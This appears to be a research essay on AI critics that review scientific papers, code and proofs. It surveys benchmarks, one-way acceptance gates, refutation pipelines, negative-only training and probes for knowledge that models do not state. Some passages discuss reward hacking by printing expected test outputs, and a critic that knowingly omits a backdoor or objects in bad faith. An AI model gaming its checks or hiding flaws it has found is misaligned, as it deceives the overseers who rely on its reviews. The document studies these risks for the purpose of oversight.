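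In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues at Google later reran part of SPOT, using its 26 mathematics and computer science papers with errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the 29 errors in one attempt. Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments and uses more computing on the hard ones, found 89.7%. In one paper, the tool constructed a counterexample to the main theorem, which Gemini had accepted as true in its single attempt.

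Jayaram and colleagues set these results beside o3's 21.1%, but warn that the scores aren't directly comparable because their own grading was more lenient. The selection of papers also affects the comparison. The 21.1% covers every kind of error in SPOT, including duplicated figures, of which o3 found none. o3 had already found 62.6% of equation and proof errors when given four attempts. Critics have probably improved a good deal since then, but less than the jump from 21% to 90% suggests.

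The Google team didn't report the precision of its tool on these papers, but it surveyed authors who had used an earlier version before submitting to two conferences. Among the respondents, 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other found the feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact, and more than 90% at each found it mostly or very helpful. Many authors evidently valued the good comments enough to tolerate a fair number of baseless ones.

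Planting flaws allows larger samples. *FLAWS* (2025) describes 713 cases in which an AI inserted an error that undermines a key claim of a peer-reviewed paper. GPT-5, the best model tested, located 39.1% of the errors even though it could name ten suspect passages each time. Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI-26 system on 783 planted flaws. It found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for the underlying model with a single prompt. The system did best on technical correctness, at 76.4%, and worst on whether a paper misrepresents its significance, at 44.8%.

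The two most recent tests appeared in November 2026 and used models from the first half of that year, which are older than the GPT-6 Pro in Liu's account. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints and had twelve reviewing systems look for them. The errors ranged from a misplaced sign to an abstract that contradicts the paper.

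The choice of model mattered most. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Nearly a thousand lines of detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3%.

Tools helped where a model couldn't have known the answer. Skepthical, the team's own system, opens the papers that a manuscript cites. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better. Across all types of error, the best system in astrophysics was Skepthical, which found 70.6%, and the best in machine learning was GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, which found 81.1%.

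This is one of the few studies that also checked whether the critics invented flaws. The systems reviewed unaltered copies of the same papers, and most had false-positive rates below 10%. Objections to the mathematics were the main source of false positives, which is a concern for anyone who hopes to use critics on proofs.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because Zubeldia and colleagues counted only clear objections, not hedged ones, AI models made most of the judgments, and Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the mathematical objections.

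Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering sentences and others by deleting them. The table shows selected results. The last column is calculated from the reported results.

| System | Planted flaws caught, of 100 | Comments made | Comments per planted flaw caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
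| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, as with CriticGPT. But a critic can sometimes catch more errors with fewer comments. GPT-5.5 caught slightly more with high reasoning than without it, and made 192 fewer comments. The last column doesn't give precision, because the papers already had flaws before anyone altered them and Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right.

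Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were deletions, which leave no faulty line for a critic reading line by line to flag. One deletion removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

The gain from pooling came from combining different systems; running the same model three times added nothing. Other evidence suggests that AI critics are less independent than their number suggests. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism more often than pairs of human reviewers (21% compared with 3%). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors coincided so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

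A critic with 70% or 80% recall misses many errors, but so do human reviewers. In controlled trials cited by the same survey, they found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. Those trials used different papers and errors from the tests of AI critics, so we can't tell from them whether current critics find more than people do, or how much more.

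We don't know how well these results carry over to natural errors. In several of the tests, an AI planted the flaws, and it may tend to plant errors that other AIs notice easily. Litvak had to discard a first set of planted flaws because the models found nearly all of them.

### What an unchecked flag can do

In many automated systems, an AI author revises its work as soon as an AI critic objects, without any check on the objection. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) traces the outcome of each objection in such a system. The author, a small model called Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A critic then accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the solution key. If the critic rejected an answer, the author saw the critique and could revise once.

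Three critics reviewed the same 100 answers: the same model that wrote them, a model from another company (gpt-oss-20b), and a much weaker model (Llama-3.1-8B) that could solve almost none of the problems. The precision figures in this table are calculated from the published counts.

| Critic | Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | Correct answers rejected, of 52 | Precision, % | Final correct answers, of 100 |
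|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the author | 41 | 18 | 69 | 58 |
| Model from another company | 27 | 1 | 96 | 64 |
| Much weaker model | 2 | 0 | 100 | 52 |

In one problem, a model had to count the circles through sets of three points in a triangle, and it correctly answered 17. The same model, acting as critic, objected that the 17 possible sets might not give 17 different circles, and cited the nine-point circle, a real theorem about triangles. In response, the model changed its answer to 7.

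The objection was specific and sounded expert. It implied that two of the 17 sets lie on the same circle. A checker could have asked the critic for such a pair, which would have been easy to test. If the answer key is right, the critic could not have produced one.

This critic rejected 18 correct answers. The author changed three of them, making all three wrong, and resubmitted the other 15 unchanged. Tanveer points out that self-review looked fairly harmless only because the author ignored most of the bad advice. If the author had followed the critic every time and spoiled all 18 answers, the final score would have been 43 by our arithmetic, nine below the score with no review.

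The critic from the other company found fewer errors but led to more repairs, 12 compared with nine, and caused no damage. The much weaker model also caused no damage, but it led to no repairs. It rejected two answers, both wrong, and the author changed neither.

This was a small pilot with cheap models. The difference between final scores of 64 and 58 could be chance, though the difference in false rejections almost certainly isn't. Because of a usage limit, the critics also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which probably hurt their judgment. Even so, the experiment shows that a critic with high recall can damage good work when nobody tests its flags. A sound checker would have stopped all 18 false rejections, though testing the flags would have taken time.

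### How many hours does a real flaw cost?

GPT-5.5 reviewed Litvak's ten papers for about $3 in total and made 512 comments. At ten minutes per comment, a person would need 85 hours to check them, or about 72 minutes for each planted flaw caught (our calculation). Ten minutes is a reasonable estimate, because the scientists in the *Nature* study averaged about seven minutes per rating, counting a criticism rated by two people as two ratings, and they were judging whether a point was sound, not working through a proof.

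If checking a flag takes $t$ hours on average and the critic's precision is $p$, the checker spends

$$\text{hours per real flaw} = \frac{t}{p}.$$

Recall limits how many flaws the checker can eventually find, but it doesn't appear in this formula. The work needed to find each flaw depends on precision and on how hard the flags are to check.

Suppose a large codebase contains 50 serious flaws, and a team has 40 hours to check flags. A broad critic has 90% recall and 5% precision, so it raises 900 flags, 45 of them correct. A selective critic has 50% recall and 50% precision, so it raises 50 flags, 25 of them correct. The team checks flags in random order.

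| | Broad critic | Selective critic |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | 900 | 50 |
| Real flaws among them | 45 | 25 |
| Hours per real flaw, at 30 minutes a flag | 10 | 1 |
| Real flaws confirmed in 40 hours, at 30 minutes a flag | about 4 | 25 |
| Hours per real flaw, at 3 minutes a flag | 1 | 0.1 |
| Real flaws confirmed in 40 hours, at 3 minutes a flag | about 40 | 25 |

At 30 minutes a flag, the team can check only 80 of the broad critic's 900 flags in its 40 hours, and it confirms about four flaws. The selective critic has barely half the recall, but the team can confirm all 25 of the real flaws it flags with 15 hours left over. If experienced programmers can find a serious flaw unaided in eight hours, they would find about five in 40 hours, so the team would do better with no critic than with the broad one.

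Running a selective critic many times can make it a broad one. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that lists ten possible issues per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical error. After ten runs, a person has about 100 issues to check, and on average one of them is the critical error. If the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the 100 is the critical error.

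Precision also falls as the author gets better, even if the critic stays the same. Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed functions in a program and 5% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 functions are flawed, it raises 80 correct flags and 45 false ones, so its precision is 64%. If only 10 are flawed, it raises 8 correct flags and about 50 false ones, and its precision is 14%. If each flag takes 30 minutes to check, the checking time per real flaw found rises from about 47 minutes to 3.6 hours. Tests with many planted flaws per paper, such as Litvak's with ten, can therefore understate how much checking time a critic would require per real flaw on careful work.

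The bottom rows of the table show how much a good witness helps. If each flag comes with a failing input that the team can run in three minutes, the team can check 800 of the broad critic's flags in 40 hours and confirm about 40 flaws, even though the critic's precision is still 5%. That is more flaws than the selective critic finds in total. A program that runs the inputs automatically would save more time and leave the team little reason to prefer the selective critic.

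## Which procedures act on the flags and ignore the all-clears?

If the critic supplies a failing input that anyone can run in three minutes, the team can check whether the flaw is real and then decide what happens to the work. If the team acts on confirmed flags and ignores all-clears, the review becomes a *one-way gate*, in which the critic can get work sent back but can't help it get approved.

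### The one-way gate

The journal that requires two human referees for the fifty-page proof doesn't rely on the critic's word when the critic raises flags. It relies on the checker, and only to determine whether a particular witness is valid. If the checker upholds no flag, the journal relies on its two referees, as it would have without a critic. It does so whether the critic declared the proof correct, returned an empty list, raised only flags that failed, or raised flags that the checker had no time to settle.

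Let $N$ be the set of submissions that the normal review would accept, $U$ the set with at least one upheld flag, and $F$ the set with a flaw. The gate accepts the submissions that are in $N$ but not in $U$, and

$$(N \setminus U) \cap F \;\subseteq\; N \cap F.$$

Every flawed submission that passes the gate would also have passed normal review. This holds for any critic, including one that is incompetent, eager to please or hostile. The worst it can do by staying silent is leave $U$ empty, and then the journal accepts exactly what it would have accepted under normal review.

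The inclusion also holds if nobody checks the flags, because a veto can only remove submissions. But unchecked vetoes can raise the share of accepted work that is flawed. Suppose the journal receives 1,000 proofs, 100 of them flawed, and the referees accept all 900 sound proofs and 40 of the flawed ones.

| Critic | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are flawed, % |
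|---|---|---|---|
| None, or always silent | 900 | 40 | 4.3 |
| Finds 12 of the 40 that the referees miss, flags checked | 900 | 28 | 3.0 |
| Objects to 450 sound proofs, flags unchecked | 450 | 40 | 8.2 |

Removing a proof only when a sound checker upholds its flag ensures that every removed proof is flawed, so neither the number nor the share of flawed proofs can rise. Acting on unchecked flags can introduce errors into correct work. In Tanveer's experiment, an AI author changed three correct answers to wrong ones after false objections.

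*RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on the code that describes computer hardware, found that the reviewers rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs. It advises teams to measure false rejections and to verify a reviewer's explanations.

The other condition is that the normal review stays as thorough as before. If a share $\pi$ of submissions is flawed, the referees miss a share $m$ of those, and the critic catches a share $r_m$ of what the referees miss, then the share of submissions that are both flawed and accepted is

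$$\pi\, m\,(1 - r_m).$$

In the example, $m$ is 40% and $r_m$ is 30%. If the referees became less careful and missed more than 57% of flawed proofs, with $r_m$ unchanged, the journal would accept more flawed work than it did with no critic. Referees may relax without meaning to, or an editor may drop one to save money. Checking flags may also take referees' time away from normal review. The broad critic described earlier raised 900 flags, which take 450 hours to check at 30 minutes each. Flags therefore need their own time budget, and when it runs out the remaining flags stay unresolved.

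The formula also shows that a critic keeps out additional flawed work only through its recall on flaws the referees would miss. A critic that finds only the flaws they would have found anyway may still save them time.

The guarantee covers each version of a proof separately. Suppose a proof has one obvious error and one subtle one. The referees might have rejected it for the obvious error, but if a critic flags that error before submission, the author fixes it, and the referees may accept the new version with the subtle error still in it. The number of flawed projects accepted could therefore rise, even though the gate never passes a version that the referees would have rejected. A colleague who reads a draft can have the same effect, so this is hardly a reason to avoid critics.

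### Refuting flags before a person sees them

The gate works badly when most flags are false, because checking them takes up nearly all of the checker's time. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, permanently ended its rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

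Agarwal's remedy is to have additional AI agents challenge each flag before a person sees it. Several agents first search different parts of a program for security flaws, and each must explain why its finding might not be exploitable. The flags then go through four stages and a final human review.

| Stage | What happens | What can dismiss a flag |
|---|---|---|
| A | One agent argues that the flaw is real. Two others argue that it isn't, having seen the claim but not the first agent's reasoning. | An AI's argument |
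| B | Two agents argue for the flaw and three against, with different amounts of background. | An AI's argument |
| C | Agents try to trigger the flaw in the running software. | A test result |
| D | A model from a different family reviews a short summary. | An AI's argument |
| Final review | A person reads the surviving reports and can revive a dismissed one. | A person's judgment |

Over 31 days and seven targets, the process dismissed about 135 of roughly 171 candidate flaws, or 79%. On the two targets where Agarwal applied the final version of the procedure uniformly, it dismissed 25 of 30. The survivors included four vulnerabilities that received entries in the public catalogue of security flaws, one of them still confidential at the time. Agarwal estimates that stage A dismissed 63% of the candidates and stage B 42% of the rest, so nearly all the dismissals rested on an AI's argument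 rather than a test.

Two cases show how unreliable those arguments can be. In an early campaign on OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, more than 80 agents endorsed a supposed flaw that would have let an attacker learn secrets by sending malformed messages and comparing the responses. All ten dedicated reviewers confirmed it. Another agent then compiled the library and ran the test cases, and found that the flaw didn't exist because the two responses that were supposed to differ were identical. Agarwal made stage C mandatory after this failure.

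The agents made the opposite error with lcms2, a color management library. They unanimously dismissed an overflow, reasoning that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes and had no plausible way to deliver it. Agarwal overrode them, and an agent with a different assignment searched the possible settings and found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered the overflow. The flaw received a catalogue entry.

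Tests can mislead too. In another campaign, an agent's test appeared to show the library leaking a value, but the test had computed that value itself.

### A dismissed flag can be a hidden all-clear

Suppose the critic of the fifty-page proof had offered $n = 39$ as its witness against the lemma. The checker would compute $1521 + 39 + 41 = 1601$, which is prime, and would rightly reject the witness. But the lemma is still false, because it fails at $n = 40$. Rejecting a witness takes one calculation, while showing that the lemma has no counterexample would take a proof about every $n$. So if an AI agent dismisses the flag by arguing that the lemma is fine, it is giving an all-clear, even though this looks like routine filtering.

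Within a one-way gate, agents that dismiss flags do limited harm. Even if they dismissed every flag, the two referees would still review the proof, so the guarantee would hold and only the critic's help would be lost. The harm is greater when people would otherwise have examined the flags as part of their normal review.

Static analyzers search code for errors without executing it, and programmers sort through the many false alarms by hand. Some teams now ask a language model which warnings to discard. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study this practice in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*. They point out that discarding a warning means claiming that no possible execution triggers the error, whereas one execution is enough to confirm it.

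One of their examples is an out-of-bounds write in an Android sound driver that both an AI filter and a manual review had missed. The code has room for 16 items and rejects any requested number above 16 before it starts writing, so the warning about it looks false. But the requested number is a 64-bit value that may be negative, and the code later shortens it to 32 bits. The value $-(2^{32} - 17)$ passes the check because it is below 16, and the shortening turns it into 17.

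Li and colleagues tested several filters on 200 warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, the filters discarded between 11 and 18 of the 40 bugs. In their own system, EVIDENT, a language model only writes a short program that sets up the relevant part of the driver, and a static analyzer decides whether the error can occur there. EVIDENT discards a warning only if the analyzer rules the error out, and keeps it if the analysis is inconclusive. With each of four language models, it discarded none of the 40 bugs and removed between 49% and 64% of the false alarms.

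The filters in which GPT-5.5 made the decision were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall because they removed more false alarms. But accuracy gives equal weight to a hidden bug and a remaining false alarm, so it is a poor measure of a refutation stage.

EVIDENT still relies partly on the language model. If the model's short program allowed only inputs from 0 to 16, the analyzer would correctly find no error in it, but the bug would remain in the driver. EVIDENT therefore requires the model to allow every value of the input's type, and it checks the short program for several common mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't prove that the short program preserves every real bug. EVIDENT missed none of the 40 bugs, but it could still wrongly dismiss as many as about 7% of real bugs (calculated at 95% confidence).

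### When is a refutation stage worth its losses?

Suppose a critic raises $R$ correct flags and $W$ false ones, and a refutation stage dismisses a share $d_R$ of the correct flags and $d_W$ of the false ones. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives the precision afterwards, which in this notation is

$$\frac{R(1-d_R)}{R(1-d_R) + W(1-d_W)}.$$

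Precision improves whenever the stage dismisses a larger share of the false flags than of the correct ones. The number of correct flags falls to $R(1-d_R)$, and the dismissed ones stay lost unless someone revives them.

Losing some correct flags can be worth it. The broad critic raised 45 correct flags and 855 false ones, and a team with 40 hours, at 30 minutes a flag, confirmed about four real flaws. If a refutation stage dismisses 20% of the correct flags and 90% of the false ones, 36 correct and about 86 false flags remain, which raises precision from 5% to about 30%. The team can then confirm about 24 real flaws in the same 40 hours. The stage discards nine correct flags, but the team would not have had time to check most of them. If each flag instead came with a failing input that took three minutes to run, the team could confirm about 40 real flaws without the refutation stage and 36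 with it.

These losses compound across stages. If each of four stages wrongly dismisses 10% of the correct flags that reach it, only 66% survive. As with recall, the average rate of wrong dismissals may be low even if the refuting agents always dismiss one kind of flaw.

The results show that the process can find real vulnerabilities, but Agarwal did not measure how many it discarded. Agarwal says the process has mechanisms against false flags but depends on a person to recover real flaws that were discarded. One person ran all the campaigns and refined the procedure along the way, and nobody has tested the stages separately.

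A team can make flags harder to dismiss. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a reviewing tool that removes a comment only if the code change under review directly contradicts it. The tool's precision was 25% to 38% and its recall was 12% to 20%. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, had higher recall (23% to 29%) but lower precision (7% to 8%) with two of the models tested. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the filter's effect.

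*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses tests to decide whether to dismiss an AI reviewer's objection. When the reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, a filter runs the original and the fixed version. If both pass the tests and give the same outputs, the filter treats the fix as unnecessary and changes the reviewer's verdict to "yes". A one-way gate would drop the objection without recording a "yes", because the tests may have missed the flaw. The reviewer may also have found a real flaw but written a fix that doesn't repair it, in which case the two versions could easily behave alike.

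An easier precaution is to let the refuting agents reorder the flags but not delete any. People then check the most promising flags first and can continue down the list if they have time.

### Ranking models without an answer key

Marro and colleagues built a benchmark that uses objections to compare AI models on mathematics too hard for people to grade. In their method, *critique-resilient benchmarking*, people only settle disputes over particular errors.

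An episode begins when model A writes a question and its own answer. Every other model may then attack A's answer or claim that the question makes no sense, and one upheld objection removes the question. This stops A from winning with questions that nobody can answer. Other models' answers count only if the question survives this check. A's answer doesn't become an answer key, but letting the question through already gives some weight to the absence of an upheld objection.

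Model B then answers the question, and A either accepts the answer or objects to it. The procedure recognizes three kinds of claim, each with its own witness:

- An *incorrectness* claim says that the answer contains a specific error. The witness may be a counterexample or an invalid step.
- An *ill-posedness* claim says that the question is defective. The witness may be two readings of it that lead to different answers.
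- An *obscurity* claim says that nobody can check the answer with reasonable effort. The witness is a particular gap, such as a major step with no justification.

An upheld obscurity claim counts against B even if the answer is right, so B can't win by writing something too vague to refute.

If A objects, A and B may argue for up to five turns each. All the other models then judge the dispute. Their verdict stands if it is unanimous, and otherwise people decide. An objection that makes several points succeeds if at least one identifies a material error. But if the objection alleges the wrong error, B wins, even if the judges believe the answer has a different one.

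In the experiment, eight models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 each wrote one question on each of 44 mathematical topics. This produced 352 questions and 2,464 answers by other models. The gate let through 271 questions, including all 44 from each of the four strongest models but only eight from GPT-3.5, even though it was allowed five attempts per topic. The table shows how the episodes ended, with some counts calculated from the published totals.

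| What happened | Result | Whose word decides | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question failed the gate | Dropped | AI judges or people | 567 |
| B gave no answer | A wins | B's own admission | 78 |
| A objected and the objection succeeded | A wins | AI judges or people | 593 |
| A objected and the objection failed | B wins | AI judges or people | 25 |
| A raised no objection | B wins | A, through its silence | 1,201 |

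Of B's 1,226 wins, 1,201 (98%) came from answers that A never challenged. Most of the losses came from claims that were tested.

Marro and colleagues convert the results into scores with a model like the one behind chess ratings. The probability that model $b$ wins on question $i$ from author $a$ is

$$\Pr(b \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\beta_b - \alpha_a - \delta_{a,i}), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

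where $\beta_b$ is $b$'s strength at answering, $\alpha_a$ is $a$'s strength at asking hard questions and catching errors, and $\delta_{a,i}$ adjusts for the individual question. They combine the two skills in $\alpha_a$ because an unchallenged answer gives no way to tell them apart.

The resulting ranking of answerers agrees fairly well with three conventional mathematics competitions. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85 for AIME 2025, 0.83 for BRUMO 2025 and 0.82 for HMMT February 2025. But four of the eight models scored above 80% on every competition and the other four below 30%, so a ranking that put the strong four above the weak four and ordered each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76 (arithmetic). The procedure clearly separates strong models from weak ones, but the correlations are little evidence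 of whether it can order the strong ones, which a benchmark for the hardest questions would need to do.

People with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science took about 90 hours to judge 186 claims, or about half an hour per claim. The 186 claims include those from preliminary experiments. The labelers could use any tool, including language models, so their verdicts weren't fully independent of AI.

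Weak models mostly agreed with these people about which objections were right. When Marro and colleagues recalculated the answerers' ranking using a single model's verdicts, it correlated at 0.98 or higher with the ranking based on human verdicts, even when the judge was GPT-3.5. But people had decided only 44 of the objections to B's answers, so the ranking could not have changed much if the weak judges replaced only those decisions.

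The earlier comparison, in which GPT-3.5 judged critiques far better than it answered questions, gave similar results for all eight models. Their verdicts matched those of GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, a stronger model used as a stand-in for the truth, on 88% to 96% of critiques. These percentages are not accuracy rates, because an error that GPT-5.4 shares with the model under test would count as agreement.

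### Training only on rejected answers

The procedures so far are for deciding what to do with finished work. Xu and colleagues apply the same rule to training, where a critic's approvals can do lasting damage because the model learns from them.

A common way to train a model on programming is to have it write several programs for each problem, run an automatic check on each one, and make the accepted programs more likely and the rejected ones less likely. GRPO, the standard method that Xu and colleagues use for comparison, gives program $i$ in a group the score

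$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the check accepts the program and 0 if it doesn't, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the average and the standard deviation of these values over the group of $G$ programs. Training raises the probability of programs with positive scores.

Suppose the model writes 16 programs and the check accepts four, two of which are wrong. Each accepted program scores about $+1.73$ and each rejected one about $-0.58$, so training reinforces the two wrong programs as strongly as the two correct ones. If a problem has two public tests, for example, a program that just prints the two expected outputs will pass. A model that finds this shortcut gets full reward for it and will use it more often, so its pass rate can rise without its programs getting better.

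Xu and colleagues' method, *negative-only policy optimization* or NOPO, never directly rewards an accepted answer. It only makes rejected answers less likely. For an answer $y$ to a problem $x$, define

$$\Delta = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model gave to it. Each rejected answer then contributes the loss

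$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}(x,y) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta \Delta}\right),$$

which training tries to reduce. The parameter $\beta$, set to 0.1 in the experiments, controls how soon the pressure eases. The slope of the loss is $2\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. It equals 1 at the start, when $\Delta = 0$, and has fallen to about 0.24 when $\Delta = -20$. The training therefore pushes hard against a rejected answer that the model still finds likely, and mostly leaves it alone once it has become much less likely than before.

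Lowering the probability of some answers necessarily raises that of others, and a rejection doesn't indicate which others. If the check rejected all 16 answers, pushing them down might only lead the model to new mistakes. NOPO therefore weights each group by the share of its answers that the check accepted:

$$\omega = \left(\frac{c}{G}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NOPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\omega \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i:\, r_i = 0} \mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}(x, y_i)\right].$$

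Here $c$ is the number of accepted answers and $\gamma$ is normally 1. A group with no accepted answers has no effect. With $\gamma = 1$, the total pressure is greatest when the check rejects half the group.

Because of the weight, NOPO doesn't ignore acceptances completely. It doesn't train the AI to imitate accepted answers, but their number affects how strongly it suppresses the rejected ones. A group in which the check wrongly accepted four answers gets the same weight as a group with four correct ones.

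Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with each method, using the checks described earlier. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one correct attempt out of 16.

| Benchmark | Check | GRPO, 4B | NOPO, 4B | GRPO, 8B | NOPO, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | Public tests | 15.9 | 19.5 | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| CodeContests | Public tests | 43.8 | 50.5 | 49.6 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 36.2 | 39.6 | 37.1 | 42.9 |
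| ZebraLogic | Constraint checks | 74.4 | 79.4 | 60.6 | 66.3 |
| OlympiadBench | LLM verifier | 74.4 | 75.3 | 77.0 | 76.5 |

NOPO outperformed GRPO by about three to seven percentage points on code and logic. On OlympiadBench, it scored 0.9 points higher with the smaller model and 0.5 points lower with the larger one. Xu and colleagues attribute the OlympiadBench results to the verifier's low recall of 9% to 13%, which left few rejected answers to learn from. OlympiadBench was also the only benchmark that used an AI critic as the check, so the experiment offers little evidence that training on an AI critic's flags works better than GRPO.

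The number of attempts also matters. Xu and colleagues tested the smaller model with 1 to 512 attempts per problem on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 1 | 25.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| CodeContests | 16 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| CodeContests | 512 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 67.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1 | 26.0 | 29.4 | 25.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
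| LiveCodeBench | 512 | 42.3 | 41.7 | 50.9 |

With a single attempt, GRPO is clearly better on CodeContests, and on LiveCodeBench NOPO does slightly worse than the untrained model. With 512 attempts, GRPO falls below the untrained model and NOPO does far better than both. GRPO seems to concentrate the model on solutions it could already find, while NOPO preserves variety. But more correct answers among 512 attempts help only someone who can identify them. The study used the complete tests to do this, and the method is meant for situations where nobody has complete tests. A user who takes the model's first program would be better off with GRPO on these two benchmarks.

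In the main comparison, the models were evaluated on the same problems they trained on, although they never saw the full tests during training. The transfer results are therefore more informative. The smaller model solved an average of 23.7% of problems on three other programming benchmarks before training, 29.5% after training on CodeContests with NOPO, and 23.3% after training on CodeContests with GRPO. Training on LiveCodeBench gave a similar pattern.

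The group weight accounts for much of the gain. On the larger model, the negative loss without the weight averaged 49.4% over the five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for GRPO and 52.1% for full NOPO. Another method, which rewards accepted answers at a tenth of the usual strength, averaged 48.8%. All methods based mainly on rejections can become unstable if training runs too long, as the model's outputs grow more random. Xu and colleagues watched for this instability and used the last version of the model saved before it began.

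Training on rejections has no guarantee like the one-way gate's. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and rejected, a quarter are wrong but accepted, and a quarter are correct. If training eliminates the rejected half and the rest grow in proportion, the correct share doubles to 50%, and the wrong but accepted share does too. The model makes fewer mistakes overall, but the check misses all of the remaining ones. Results on CodeContests were better than this calculation suggests. After training with NOPO, the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6%, whereas in the calculation it stays at 50%.

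## What if the critic sees a flaw and says nothing, or objects in bad faith?

A one-way gate stops a critic from getting flawed work approved, but it can't make the critic report what it finds. A critic with its own aims might recognize a backdoor and leave it out of its review. It might also raise objections to waste the checker's time or to help a program it favors. Even a critic without bad motives can leave out a flaw, because language models can sometimes tell that an answer is poor without explaining why.

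### Detecting a flaw without explaining it

Saunders and colleagues measured this in 2022, using the models they had trained to critique summaries. They compared how well a model generates answers, discriminates between good and poor ones, and critiques them. One model did all three tasks, so it had the same knowledge available for each. To put the abilities on one scale, they measured the quality of the answers that each ability leads to:

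- *G* is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- *D* is the quality when the model writes two answers and picks the one it rates less likely to contain a flaw.
- *C* is the quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and a person picks the answer whose critique reveals the less serious flaw. Invalid critiques count as least serious.

| Gap | What a positive gap means | Result |
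|---|---|---|
| D − G | The model can tell which of its own answers are poor | Positive, unless the model couldn't do the task at all |
| C − G | Its critiques help people pick better answers | Positive, with the same exception |
| D − C | It detects poor answers better than it explains what is wrong with them | Positive for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, negative for addition and reading comprehension |

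For summaries, the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them stayed about the same as the models got larger. Showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one improved their choices, but those choices still seemed worse than ones based on the model's own ratings.

The negative results probably reflect an advantage of the critic's role. A critic can raise an objection it has little confidence in because somebody will check it, but a model rating an answer itself doesn't get that help.

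A positive gap doesn't prove that the model noticed a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might instead recognize a labeler's writing style and guess that this labeler's summaries tend to be poor. The gap also doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, since the researchers had only trained it to imitate human critiques.

Later studies looked for knowledge that models don't state, using *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes could recover both the answer a model gave and the correct answer, even when the two differed. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a small model's program will be correct before the model has written any of it. Given one task the model will get right and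 one it will get wrong, the probe ranks them correctly about 84% of the time, compared with 66% for a guess based on prompt length. The probe probably detects how hard the task is for the model. It can't be detecting a particular bug, because there is no code yet. It could therefore help people decide where to look, but it doesn't give them a specific flaw to check.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models encode more factual knowledge than their outputs show. They asked three models roughly 1,700 factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and measured how often a score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Scores from a probe of the model's internal activations beat every score based on its outputs, by an average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

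One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma was far more likely to answer "BMW" than "Volvo", but the probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. The models in this test were small and were recalling facts rather than reviewing work, so the 40% is not an estimate of the share of flaws a critic leaves out.

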